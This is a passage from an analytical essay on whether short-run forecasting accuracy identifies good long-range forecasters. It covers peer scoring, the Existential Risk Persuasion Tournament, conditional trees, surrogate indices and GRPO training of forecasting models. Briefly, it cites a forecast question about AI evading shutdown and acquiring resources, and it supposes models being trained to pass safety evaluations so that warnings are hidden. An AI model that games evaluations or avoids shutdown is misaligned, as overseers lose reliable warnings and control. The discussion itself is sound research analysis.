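The 37,079 questions came from tests of mathematics, science, law, reading and general knowledge. All had known answers, and none were about the future. The correlation across topics between average peer scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in science and mathematics because models' prior beliefs differ less there. If so, long-range forecasting would be difficult for it, since even well-informed forecasters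 start from very different assumptions about the next 30 years.

Shared mistakes could be a bigger obstacle than deception. Developers train language models on much of the same text, so several models might make the same error about 2050, and an answer that repeats the error could score higher than one that corrects it. Researchers can detect this on a mathematics test by looking up the answers, but they can't check forecasts about 2050 until then, so training could reinforce the error for years while the peer scores improved.

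## Whether short-run accuracy identifies good long-run forecasters

People often decide whose forecasts about 2100 to trust by looking at who forecast recent events correctly. This assumes that some people are consistently better forecasters than others, and that they are still better on questions that take decades to resolve. There is good evidence that skill is consistent, but very little that it extends to long-run questions, because few people have made scorable forecasts over both short and long horizons.

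Short-run accuracy may not identify good long-run forecasters. In the forecasts from 1988 and 1997, the proliferation experts beat the "no change" rule at 25 years but not at five, so their five-year record gave no reason to prefer them to the rule.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to collect both short-run and long-run forecasts from the same people was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions with dates ranging from the next two years to 2100. The questions included the cost of hydrogen in 2024 and the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, the tournament's definition of extinction.

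The tournament had four stages. Participants gave their own forecasts with written reasons, then revised them while working in teams and reading each other's arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others.

For dates after 2030, the organisers used a different form of reciprocal scoring from the one in the earlier experiments. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Karger and colleagues had proposed this pairing in 2022, calling it "shadowing". It solves one problem with paying people to match their peers, since a dissenter can report a 20% risk, predict that everyone else will say 1%, and still earn a high peer score. However, the peer score then does not directly reward the dissenter's own forecast.

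In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI, where experts in the field put the risk of extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

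A reader who wants a single number has to choose between these groups, and might choose the superforecasters because of their short-run record. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster research against the danger of engineered pandemics, favours their estimates. It gives three reasons: people with lower risk estimates had better peer scores, people with high estimates showed signs of a bias towards pessimism, and there is a small amount of evidence comparing the two groups' records on questions several years ahead.

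### Peer scores and estimates of risk

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. The median estimates of AI risk among the top fifth of experts were closer to those of superforecasters than to those of experts as a whole.

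If peer scores measure general forecasting ability, this is evidence for the lower estimates. But people who use their own opinion as a guide to everyone else's would produce the same pattern. Suppose the group's median estimate is 1%, and each person's guess at the median falls halfway between their own estimate and the true median. Someone at 0.5% guesses 0.75% and misses by 0.25 percentage points. Someone at 20% guesses 10.5% and misses by 9.5 points. The person at 20% gets a much worse peer score even if 20% is the right answer. When the median is close to zero, nobody can be far below it, so large errors in percentage points come almost entirely from people with high estimates.

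Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. People who are mistaken about others' opinions may also be mistaken about AI, but that link would have to be shown separately.

Superforecasters had better peer scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so familiarity could explain their advantage. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues advised treating peer scores warily until they proved useful, for example by predicting outcomes. Nobody can yet check whether they do so for the questions about 2100.

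### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

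The superforecasters and the subject experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. So the superforecasters' earlier records had some predictive value, but the superforecasters had no visible advantage over the experts.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on short-run scores, because the no-change rule's good record on such questions gives little reason to believe its prediction that the world will avoid catastrophe until 2100.

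The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. That gain was more than five times the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, so an organiser would have done better to take the median than to look for the most accurate group. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

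The groups disagreed most on the questions about AI. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU uses exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests the reading of long passages. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
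| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four outcomes reflect AI improving faster than most people expected, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. If they were independent, the ratios could be multiplied to favour the experts by a factor of about 65, which would be strong evidence.

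The experts' better short-run accuracy on AI doesn't necessarily mean they are more likely to be right about AI in 2100. On the climate questions, they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

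The choice of questions affects who looks more accurate. A reader who thinks only AI benchmarks are relevant to AI risk would favour the AI experts, while one who counts all 38 questions has no reason to prefer either group. The AI experts and climate experts were largely different people, so the results don't mean that the same experts were right about AI and wrong about climate.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

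The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants who had been most accurate up to 2025 were not noticeably more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate, so the accuracy scores don't support either side of the dispute.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, Avital Morris (2023) reports that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were supposed to predict. Two people who give identical answers about 2024 get identical scores, so those scores can't be used to choose between their forecasts for 2100. The institute has since looked for near-term questions on which the two groups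 disagree.

Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation for the dispute, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when outcomes are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. That fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only around 2060, which gives no reason to expect anything unusual in 2024. Sceptics are also just as safe from embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

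To test whether short-run skill carries over to long-run questions, researchers would need to compare forecasters' accuracy on both. They can't yet do this with the tournament because none of its long-run outcomes is known. A correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates shows only whether more accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates.

Skilled forecasters' estimates might be neither higher nor lower on average than those of unskilled forecasters. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 10%. Skilled forecasters all say 10%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half say 19%. Both groups average 10%, so skill is uncorrelated with the estimates. The skilled forecasters still have a better expected Brier score, by 0.0081, because their answers are less scattered.

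Groups with similar median estimates will eventually get similar median scores, though. If the median estimate for a catastrophe is 1% among both the most accurate quarter of participants and the least accurate quarter, both groups will have a median Brier score of 0.0001 on that question if the catastrophe doesn't happen and 0.98 if it does. If skill carries over to the distant future, it will have to appear in how widely each group's estimates vary, or on questions where accurate and inaccurate people gave different answers.

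The data are also too limited to rule out a modest relationship. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions measure skill with a lot of error, which makes real relationships look weaker. Suppose the correlation between lasting skill and long-run risk estimates is 0.3, but only 30% of the variation in short-run scores comes from lasting skill. The expected observed correlation is then $0.3\times\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.16, and a study of this size would fail to find a statistically significant correlation about four times in ten.

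The long-run estimates are also uncertain measurements. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low. When the institute asked the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but the tournament didn't test this.

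Participants were also more alike than a random sample would be, which makes correlations harder to find. The superforecasters had all earned that label for short-run accuracy, so the tournament included few people with poor records. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider existential risk a priority. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

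Another comment on the announcement notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community also have strong short-run records, and that both give AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average superforecaster does. This is an informal observation about a few cases, but it suggests that someone who wanted to follow the best short-run forecasters would still have to choose among them.

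### Forecasting the results of long trials

Randomised trials offer a more direct test. A trial compares people randomly chosen to receive a programme with people who weren't, and researchers sometimes measure the difference again many years later. In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), David Rhys Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger used seven trials that had followed participants for at least five years. They collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, who predicted both short-run and long-run effects.

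Bernard describes the design in a funding proposal, Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. Early results, typically from two years after each trial began, were public, but later results were not, and Bernard expected to receive them in spring 2023. Predicting a tenth-year result from second-year data is therefore something like making an eight-year forecast that researchers can score within months.

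Predicting the trial's later results was slightly easier than making a real eight-year forecast. Nobody outside the trial could know the results, but forecasters already knew about the recessions, elections and epidemics of the intervening years. A forecaster in the trial's second year would have had to predict those events as well.

The study compared academics, members of the public and experienced forecasters with excellent records on resolved questions from sites such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. If the experienced forecasters predict trial results years ahead better than the other groups, a past record is useful for choosing people to answer questions that take that long to resolve.

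The experienced forecasters and the academics both did better than members of the public on every measure. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics on the study's main measure, a log score that takes account of the whole range of effects a forecaster considered possible. The two groups did not differ significantly in the distance between their best guesses and the true effects.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two people both guess that a programme will raise test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, but the confident one describes their uncertainty with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.05, and the cautious one uses 0.15. Each is scored by the log of the probability density they gave to the true value. If the true effect is 0.12, the confident person scores 2.00 and the cautious one 0.97, a lead of about one point for the confident person. If the true effect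 is 0.30, both guesses miss by 0.20, but the confident person scores −5.92 and the cautious one 0.09, a difference of about six points.

Everyone in the study was overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were less so, and Bernard believes this accounts for much of their advantage. They may therefore have carried over from short questions a better sense of how wrong they could be, with little or no improvement in their best guesses. That sense is still valuable over long horizons, where economists and political experts tend to underestimate how much can change in the extra time.

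Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the place where it ran. They found no evidence that any of this improved accuracy, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to train long-range forecasters with a short lesson.

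The group of experienced forecasters was small. Bernard had hoped to recruit 30 but spent only $1,100 of the $3,000 budget, enough to pay about 11 people at the planned rate of $50 an hour for two hours. Most of those approached were busy, and for many $50 an hour wasn't enough. A comparison between groups also can't show whether, within each group, the people who did best on two-year effects also did best on ten-year ones. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* concedes, predicting the effects of a development programme is very different from predicting a biological catastrophe within the next century.

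### How stable is individual skill?

A track record helps in choosing forecasters only if the same people do well repeatedly. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) tested this in *Forecasting Social Science*, using the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people predict study results before they are published. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects.

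Accuracy on one study was substantially correlated with accuracy on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identify a group they call superforecasters. Other signs an organiser might use were less reliable. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a particular study's field didn't help. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than others, but repeat forecasters outside the panel did not. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

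This supports judging forecasters by their record instead of their credentials or confidence, at least for more questions of the same kind. But the correlation is between studies, not between short and long horizons, and part of it could come from a single habit. Forecasters on the platform overestimated treatment effects on average, so someone who always guessed smaller effects than everyone else would tend to do well across studies without knowing anything about the particular treatments.

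The tournament's short-run questions may also have rewarded forecasters for expecting little change. Someone with that habit would have done well on most of the questions but badly on the AI benchmarks. The long-run answers also seem to reflect a general outlook, because participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. A forecaster who expects little change can be accurate for years and then do badly on the long-run questions where large changes matter most.

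### What the 2030 questions can test

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test whether the people who were accurate on questions resolving by 2025 are also accurate at this medium range, and whether the best medium-range forecasters have different views about existential risk. The questions cover the cost of hydrogen, global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, spending on computer research, and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work.

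One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 divided by 0.91). The 2030 questions about existential risk itself will provide even less evidence, because nearly everyone expected humanity to survive until then. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million.

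Short-run and medium-run accuracy could turn out to be correlated even if nobody had any general forecasting skill. Someone who underestimated how far AI would advance by 2024 will probably have underestimated its progress by 2030 as well, because both forecasts came from the same view of the technology. Researchers could test for this by comparing people across subjects. If those who did best on the climate and nuclear questions up to 2025 also do best on the AI questions in 2030, that would be much better evidence that a short-run record identifies people worth trusting on longer questions, though only up to eight years ahead.

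## Intermediate indicators and what they can stand in for

An intermediate indicator is an early event or measurement that people expect to provide evidence about a distant outcome. For example, a war between major powers in 2028 would change many people's estimates of nuclear risk for the rest of the century, regardless of who had predicted it. Some questions that resolve by 2030 can therefore provide evidence about 2100 as well as help rank forecasters.

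### What one early answer is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to some outcome $U$ by 2100 and a 30% chance to an event $C$ by 2030, and would raise the estimate of $U$ to 40% if $C$ happened. The estimate for the case where $C$ doesn't happen then follows, because the two conditional probabilities have to average out to 20%:

$$P(U\mid \text{not } C) = \frac{0.20-0.3\times0.40}{0.7} \approx 0.114.$$

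Before learning about $C$, the forecaster expects a Brier score of $0.2\times0.8 = 0.160$ on $U$. Afterwards the expected score is

$$0.3\times0.40\times0.60 + 0.7\times0.114\times0.886 \approx 0.143.$$

Learning the answer therefore removes about 11% of the expected loss. In general, if $c$ is the probability of $C$ and $d$ is the gap between the two conditional probabilities, the saving is $c(1-c)d^2$. Dramatic events often make poor indicators because they are so unlikely. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the probability of $U$ from 20% to 80%, the saving is only 0.0036, about a fifth of the saving from $C$.

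The calculation depends on the 40%, which nobody has scored. The forecaster gets a score for the 30% when $C$ resolves, but the 40% can't be scored until $U$ resolves, and it can't be scored at all if $C$ never happens. If $C$ actually has no bearing on $U$, a forecaster who moves to 40% or 11.4% raises the expected loss from 0.160 to 0.177, an increase as large as the reduction they were hoping for.

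### Looking for informative questions

In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed that tournaments should score the quality of questions as well as forecasts. Their simplest suggestion is to collect early indicators that each correlate strongly with the distant outcome but only weakly with one another, so they don't all repeat the same information.

A conditional tree is more demanding. It starts with an early event and gives the probabilities of later events both if the early event happens and if it doesn't. In one illustration, the early event is AI scoring above 70% on a programming test by 2030. The chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't. A deliberately bad tree starts with the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, and the chance of fast growth is 15% whether or not they win.

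To compare early events, Karger and colleagues ask a panel for forecasts on both branches and calculate an "Evidence Ratio":

$$\frac{|\bar p_A-\bar p_{\text{not }A}|}{\varepsilon+(s_A+s_{\text{not }A})/2}.$$

$\bar p$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the panel's forecasts of the later event on each branch, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points on both branches, the ratio is about 3.5 for the programming test and zero for the Red Sox.

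The formula leaves out the probability of $A$, so an almost impossible event could get a high ratio. Karger and colleagues therefore tell teams to look for events that are both reasonably likely and informative. The ratio also rises when forecasters agree about what $A$ would mean, which is a harder problem. If they all share the same mistaken theory, the standard deviations are small and the question scores very well.

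The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried the method in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked which events would most change each person's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

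The researchers rated each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. A question whose answer would settle the matter would rate 100%, and the example with $C$ and $U$ rates about 10% if uncertainty is measured with the log score. The best question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The next best, at 3.6%, was about AI systems restricting people's lives by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. None of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites rated above 0.28%. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

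That is less impressive than it sounds, since the websites weren't trying to find questions that would change estimates of extinction risk. The ratings also come entirely from eight people's conditional forecasts, so they measure how much forecasters expect to learn, which may differ from how much they should learn. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve from 2030 onward, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. This would test whether forecasters can predict their own changes, but they could change their estimates as predicted even if their conditional forecasts were bad.

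The top-rated question also shows a trade-off between how early an indicator appears and how informative it is. Mass deaths from AI would be very informative about the chance of extinction because the world would already be partway to it, but the warning might come too late to be much use. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) contains ten questions from the project in an online series that runs until July 2100.

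### Trying to settle a disagreement about AI

Informative questions might also bring people who disagree closer together. Karger and colleagues found that months of discussion in the 2022 existential risk tournament barely moved either side. The following spring, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, that would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

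The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Even the small convergence was partly due to outside events, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

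The participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas and tested 33 of them with ten-minute forecasts. Four questions, including one with a 2070 horizon, got about an hour each. The table gives median answers for some of the questions. "Risk" means the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with one another.

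| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
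| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues found, the one about evaluators was the best at bringing the sides together. They illustrate it with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators found those abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they didn't, the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22%. That makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. Their own figure is 21.5, because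 they measure the improvement on a log scale. By either figure, the question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The arithmetic suggests why better questions are so hard to find. Yael's two possible estimates average out to Yael's current 22.9%, as they must if Yael is consistent, and Blake's average out to Blake's current estimate. If both gave the finding the same chance, the expected gap would be exactly what it is now. Yael gives it a 31.5% chance and expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points, while Blake gives it 15% and expects the gap to fall to 20.9. The expected convergence comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the evaluators are to find anything.

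On an ideal question, people disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk at 1% and 40%, but would both say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. Waiting until 2030 would end almost all of their disagreement. The real participants often disagreed about what an event would mean. For example, both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but it would have reassured only the concerned group.

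Two people can also picture different events when told that the answer to a question is "yes". If the question was whether an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried participant might picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a technicality. Several answers together might narrow the gap by more than 5%, but the participants didn't give forecasts for combinations of events. Adding up the effects would count the same information more than once if the events tend to happen together.

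Most of the questions run until 2030, and even a surprising answer may not change the two groups' estimates of the risk much. For example, both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematics problems by then, but they said their estimates would hardly change if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the 2030 answers to show which group understood the near future better, but leaves open how much that should affect trust in that group's estimates for 2100.

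### One quantity at many dates

Forecasters don't need a theory about which events matter if the indicator is an earlier value of the quantity they are forecasting. In 2022, Metaculus launched a series on 30 quantities tracked by the statistics website Our World in Data, such as carbon dioxide emissions, nuclear stockpiles and life expectancy in rich countries. Forecasters predicted each quantity for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Members of the public could answer all 30 questions, and about 20 of the site's most accurate forecasters worked on 20 of them.

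How much the value in 2025 helps predict the value in 2052 depends on why the quantity changes. If it follows a random walk, with independent changes each year, learning the first three years' changes removes 10% (3/30) of the variance of the value 30 years ahead and 3% of the variance at 100 years.

Early values are more informative when the main uncertainty is about a lasting trend. Suppose a quantity changes each year by a fixed amount plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the fixed amount has a standard deviation of 0.5. Three years of data then reduce the variance of the forecast for year 30 by 49%. This assumes that the trend lasts all 30 years, which three years of data can't establish.

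Another weakness of the series as a source of long-range forecasts is that it offered accuracy prizes only for the two earliest dates. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the 2023 forecasts and another $8,000 for 2025, but for the three later dates it offered only $4,000 for good comments. A forecaster who wanted to win money therefore had much less reason to research 2122 carefully than the next three years.

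### The surrogate index

When researchers have data on both the early and late outcomes of past cases, they can estimate the link between them instead of asking forecasters to judge it. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method for this called the surrogate index, which predicts the long-term effect of a treatment, such as a job-training programme, from several short-term outcomes.

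The method combines a recent experiment that has only short-term results with an older set of data that has both short-term and long-term results. Let $Y$ be the long-term outcome, $S$ the short-term outcomes and $X$ people's background characteristics. Researchers use the older data to estimate the index,

$$\mu(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X],$$

which is the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term outcomes and backgrounds. They calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and treat it as if it were the real long-term outcome. With random assignment, the estimated effect is

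$$\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{treated}] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{control}].$$

Suppose that in older records, people who had a job at 18 months went on to work 60% of the time over nine years, compared with 25% for everyone else. If a programme raises the share with a job at 18 months from 40% to 50%, the predicted long-term effect is $0.10\times35$, or 3.5 percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions this requires besides a sound experiment. Surrogacy means that once $S$ and $X$ are known, knowing whether someone received the treatment does not help predict $Y$. Comparability means that people with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets. Comparability is less plausible over longer horizons. To predict an effect 30 years ahead, researchers need data on people whose early results were measured at least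 30 years ago, in a different economy. No such data exist for an outcome that has never happened, such as human extinction, so forecasters have to go back to judging the link themselves.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The estimate's standard error was 35% smaller than when using the actual long-term data, because the index leaves out later changes in employment that had nothing to do with the programme.

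Bernard got more mixed results from two Colombian trials that paid students to stay in education. He used one trial as the older data and predicted the results of the other, where he also knew the true effects. When he used all the short-term outcomes up to eight years after the programmes began, his predictions for year 12 always fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the true effects. This was a fairly easy test, because two of the three programmes had almost no long-term effect.

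The third programme offered students $300 if they went on to tertiary education, and it had an effect. When Bernard used only secondary-school enrolment from the early years, the index predicted an effect close to zero. Adding repeated grades, dropouts and graduation from secondary school barely improved the prediction. Nearly all the predictive power came from knowing whether students had entered tertiary education by year eight, which is almost the long-term outcome itself. He concludes that the method works well over four or five years but struggles at around ten.

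The question about mass deaths from AI involved the same trade-off. The tertiary-education programme also shows how surrogacy can fail, because a payment for going to university could change what students did after school without changing their school records.

### When a better marker comes with a worse outcome

A missing channel can also reverse the sign of the effect. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves an early marker that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse.

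The best-known medical case involves heart attack survivors. Those who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results were published in 1991, therefore gave either one of the drugs or a placebo to about 1,500 survivors whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

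As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of patients with extra beats die, compared with 5% of those without, and a drug stops the beats in 80% of patients who have them. A surrogate index would predict that deaths fall from 10% to $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times10\% = 6\%$. If the drug also causes other rhythm problems that kill 6% of patients, deaths rise to about 12%. The prediction could be wrong even if the drug were harmless, because extra beats may be a sign of heart damage rather than the cause of death, and stopping them would leave the damage in place.

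Researchers can guard against this by using earlier experiments to learn how a treatment's effect on the marker relates to its effect on the final outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) develops a method for doing this with many past experiments. The method suits online companies, which run many experiments, far better than it suits people forecasting outcomes in 2060.

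Conditional forecasts can similarly mislead anyone who uses them to choose a policy. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations, which might reduce the risk but would probably pass only if AI had become alarming. A forecaster could therefore be right to raise the risk estimate on hearing that the rules had passed, but that would not be a reason for a government to reject them.

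### When the indicator becomes the target

Indicators are most tempting as targets because they arrive early and so provide quick feedback. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which studies how companies judge their experiments, the simplest approach is to treat the short-term effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-term effect.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways for a newspaper to choose which subscribers to offer discounts. The discounts' effect estimated from a surrogate index was close to the estimate from actual revenue over 18 months, and choosing subscribers by the index increased revenue. Choosing them by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice. A discount costs money immediately and pays off later if the subscriber stays, so early revenue is a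 poor target even though it is part of the long-term total.

A forecaster who trains on an indicator can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose a country's carbon emissions next year depend partly on its power stations, which will still matter in 20 years, and partly on the weather and the business cycle, which won't. If the weather and the business cycle account for 75% of the variance in next year's emissions, and the power stations for the other 25%, someone who understands only the weather and the business cycle would score better on next year's emissions than someone who understands only the power stations. Yet the higher scorer would know nothing useful about emissions in 20 years.

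The link can also weaken because people respond to the indicator. In the example that began this section, let $U$ be a catastrophe from AI and let $C$ be a finding by evaluators that AI has dangerous abilities. By the forecaster's estimates, evaluators would make the finding in 60% of the cases where a catastrophe follows and in 22.5% of the others. Suppose developers start training their models to pass the evaluators' tests, and this hides half of the warnings before a catastrophe. A finding should then raise the estimated risk only to 25%, and no finding should lower it only to 18.4%. The expected reduction in the Brier score shrinks from 0.017 to 0.0008. A forecaster could learn how often evaluators now make such findings, score well on those questions, and still wrongly lower their estimate of the risk to 11.4% whenever evaluators find nothing.

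## What happens when models are trained on questions that resolve quickly

Developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding them when they are right about real events. The rewards have to come from questions that resolve within days, weeks or months, since nobody can yet check a forecast about 2050. This training has made models better at questions that resolve quickly, but it may not improve their forecasts about the distant future and could make them worse.

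### Learning from events after the cutoff

A language model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff in June 2024 was not trained on the result of an election that November, but its developer can look the result up. The developer can therefore write a question about the election, show the model only news from before a chosen date, ask for a probability and score the answer immediately.

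The model answers each question several times. Its wording is partly random, so its reasoning might lead to forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Suppose the event doesn't happen and the reward is the negative Brier score. The four answers earn −0.01, −0.04, −0.09 and −0.36, for an average of −0.125. The developer then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce the three answers that beat the average, especially the 10%, and less likely to produce the 60%. Researchers call this method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO.

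A poor forecast may score well on any one question by luck. If an event with a 30% chance happens, training favours a forecast of 60% over one of 30%. But the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so over many similar questions training moves the forecasts towards 30%.

The original version of GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which ruins this balance. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that the division can make a model aim for the wrong probability. Suppose the true probability of a yes is $q$ and the model's answers cluster closely around $p$. For the Brier score, their result implies that training pushes the model towards

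$$\tilde q = \frac{qp}{qp+(1-q)(1-p)}$$

instead of $q$. If $q$ and $p$ are both 20%, the target is 5.9%. This happens because rewards are most spread out when the less expected outcome occurs, so the division shrinks what the model learns from surprises. As the answers fall, the target falls further, and the model drifts towards zero.

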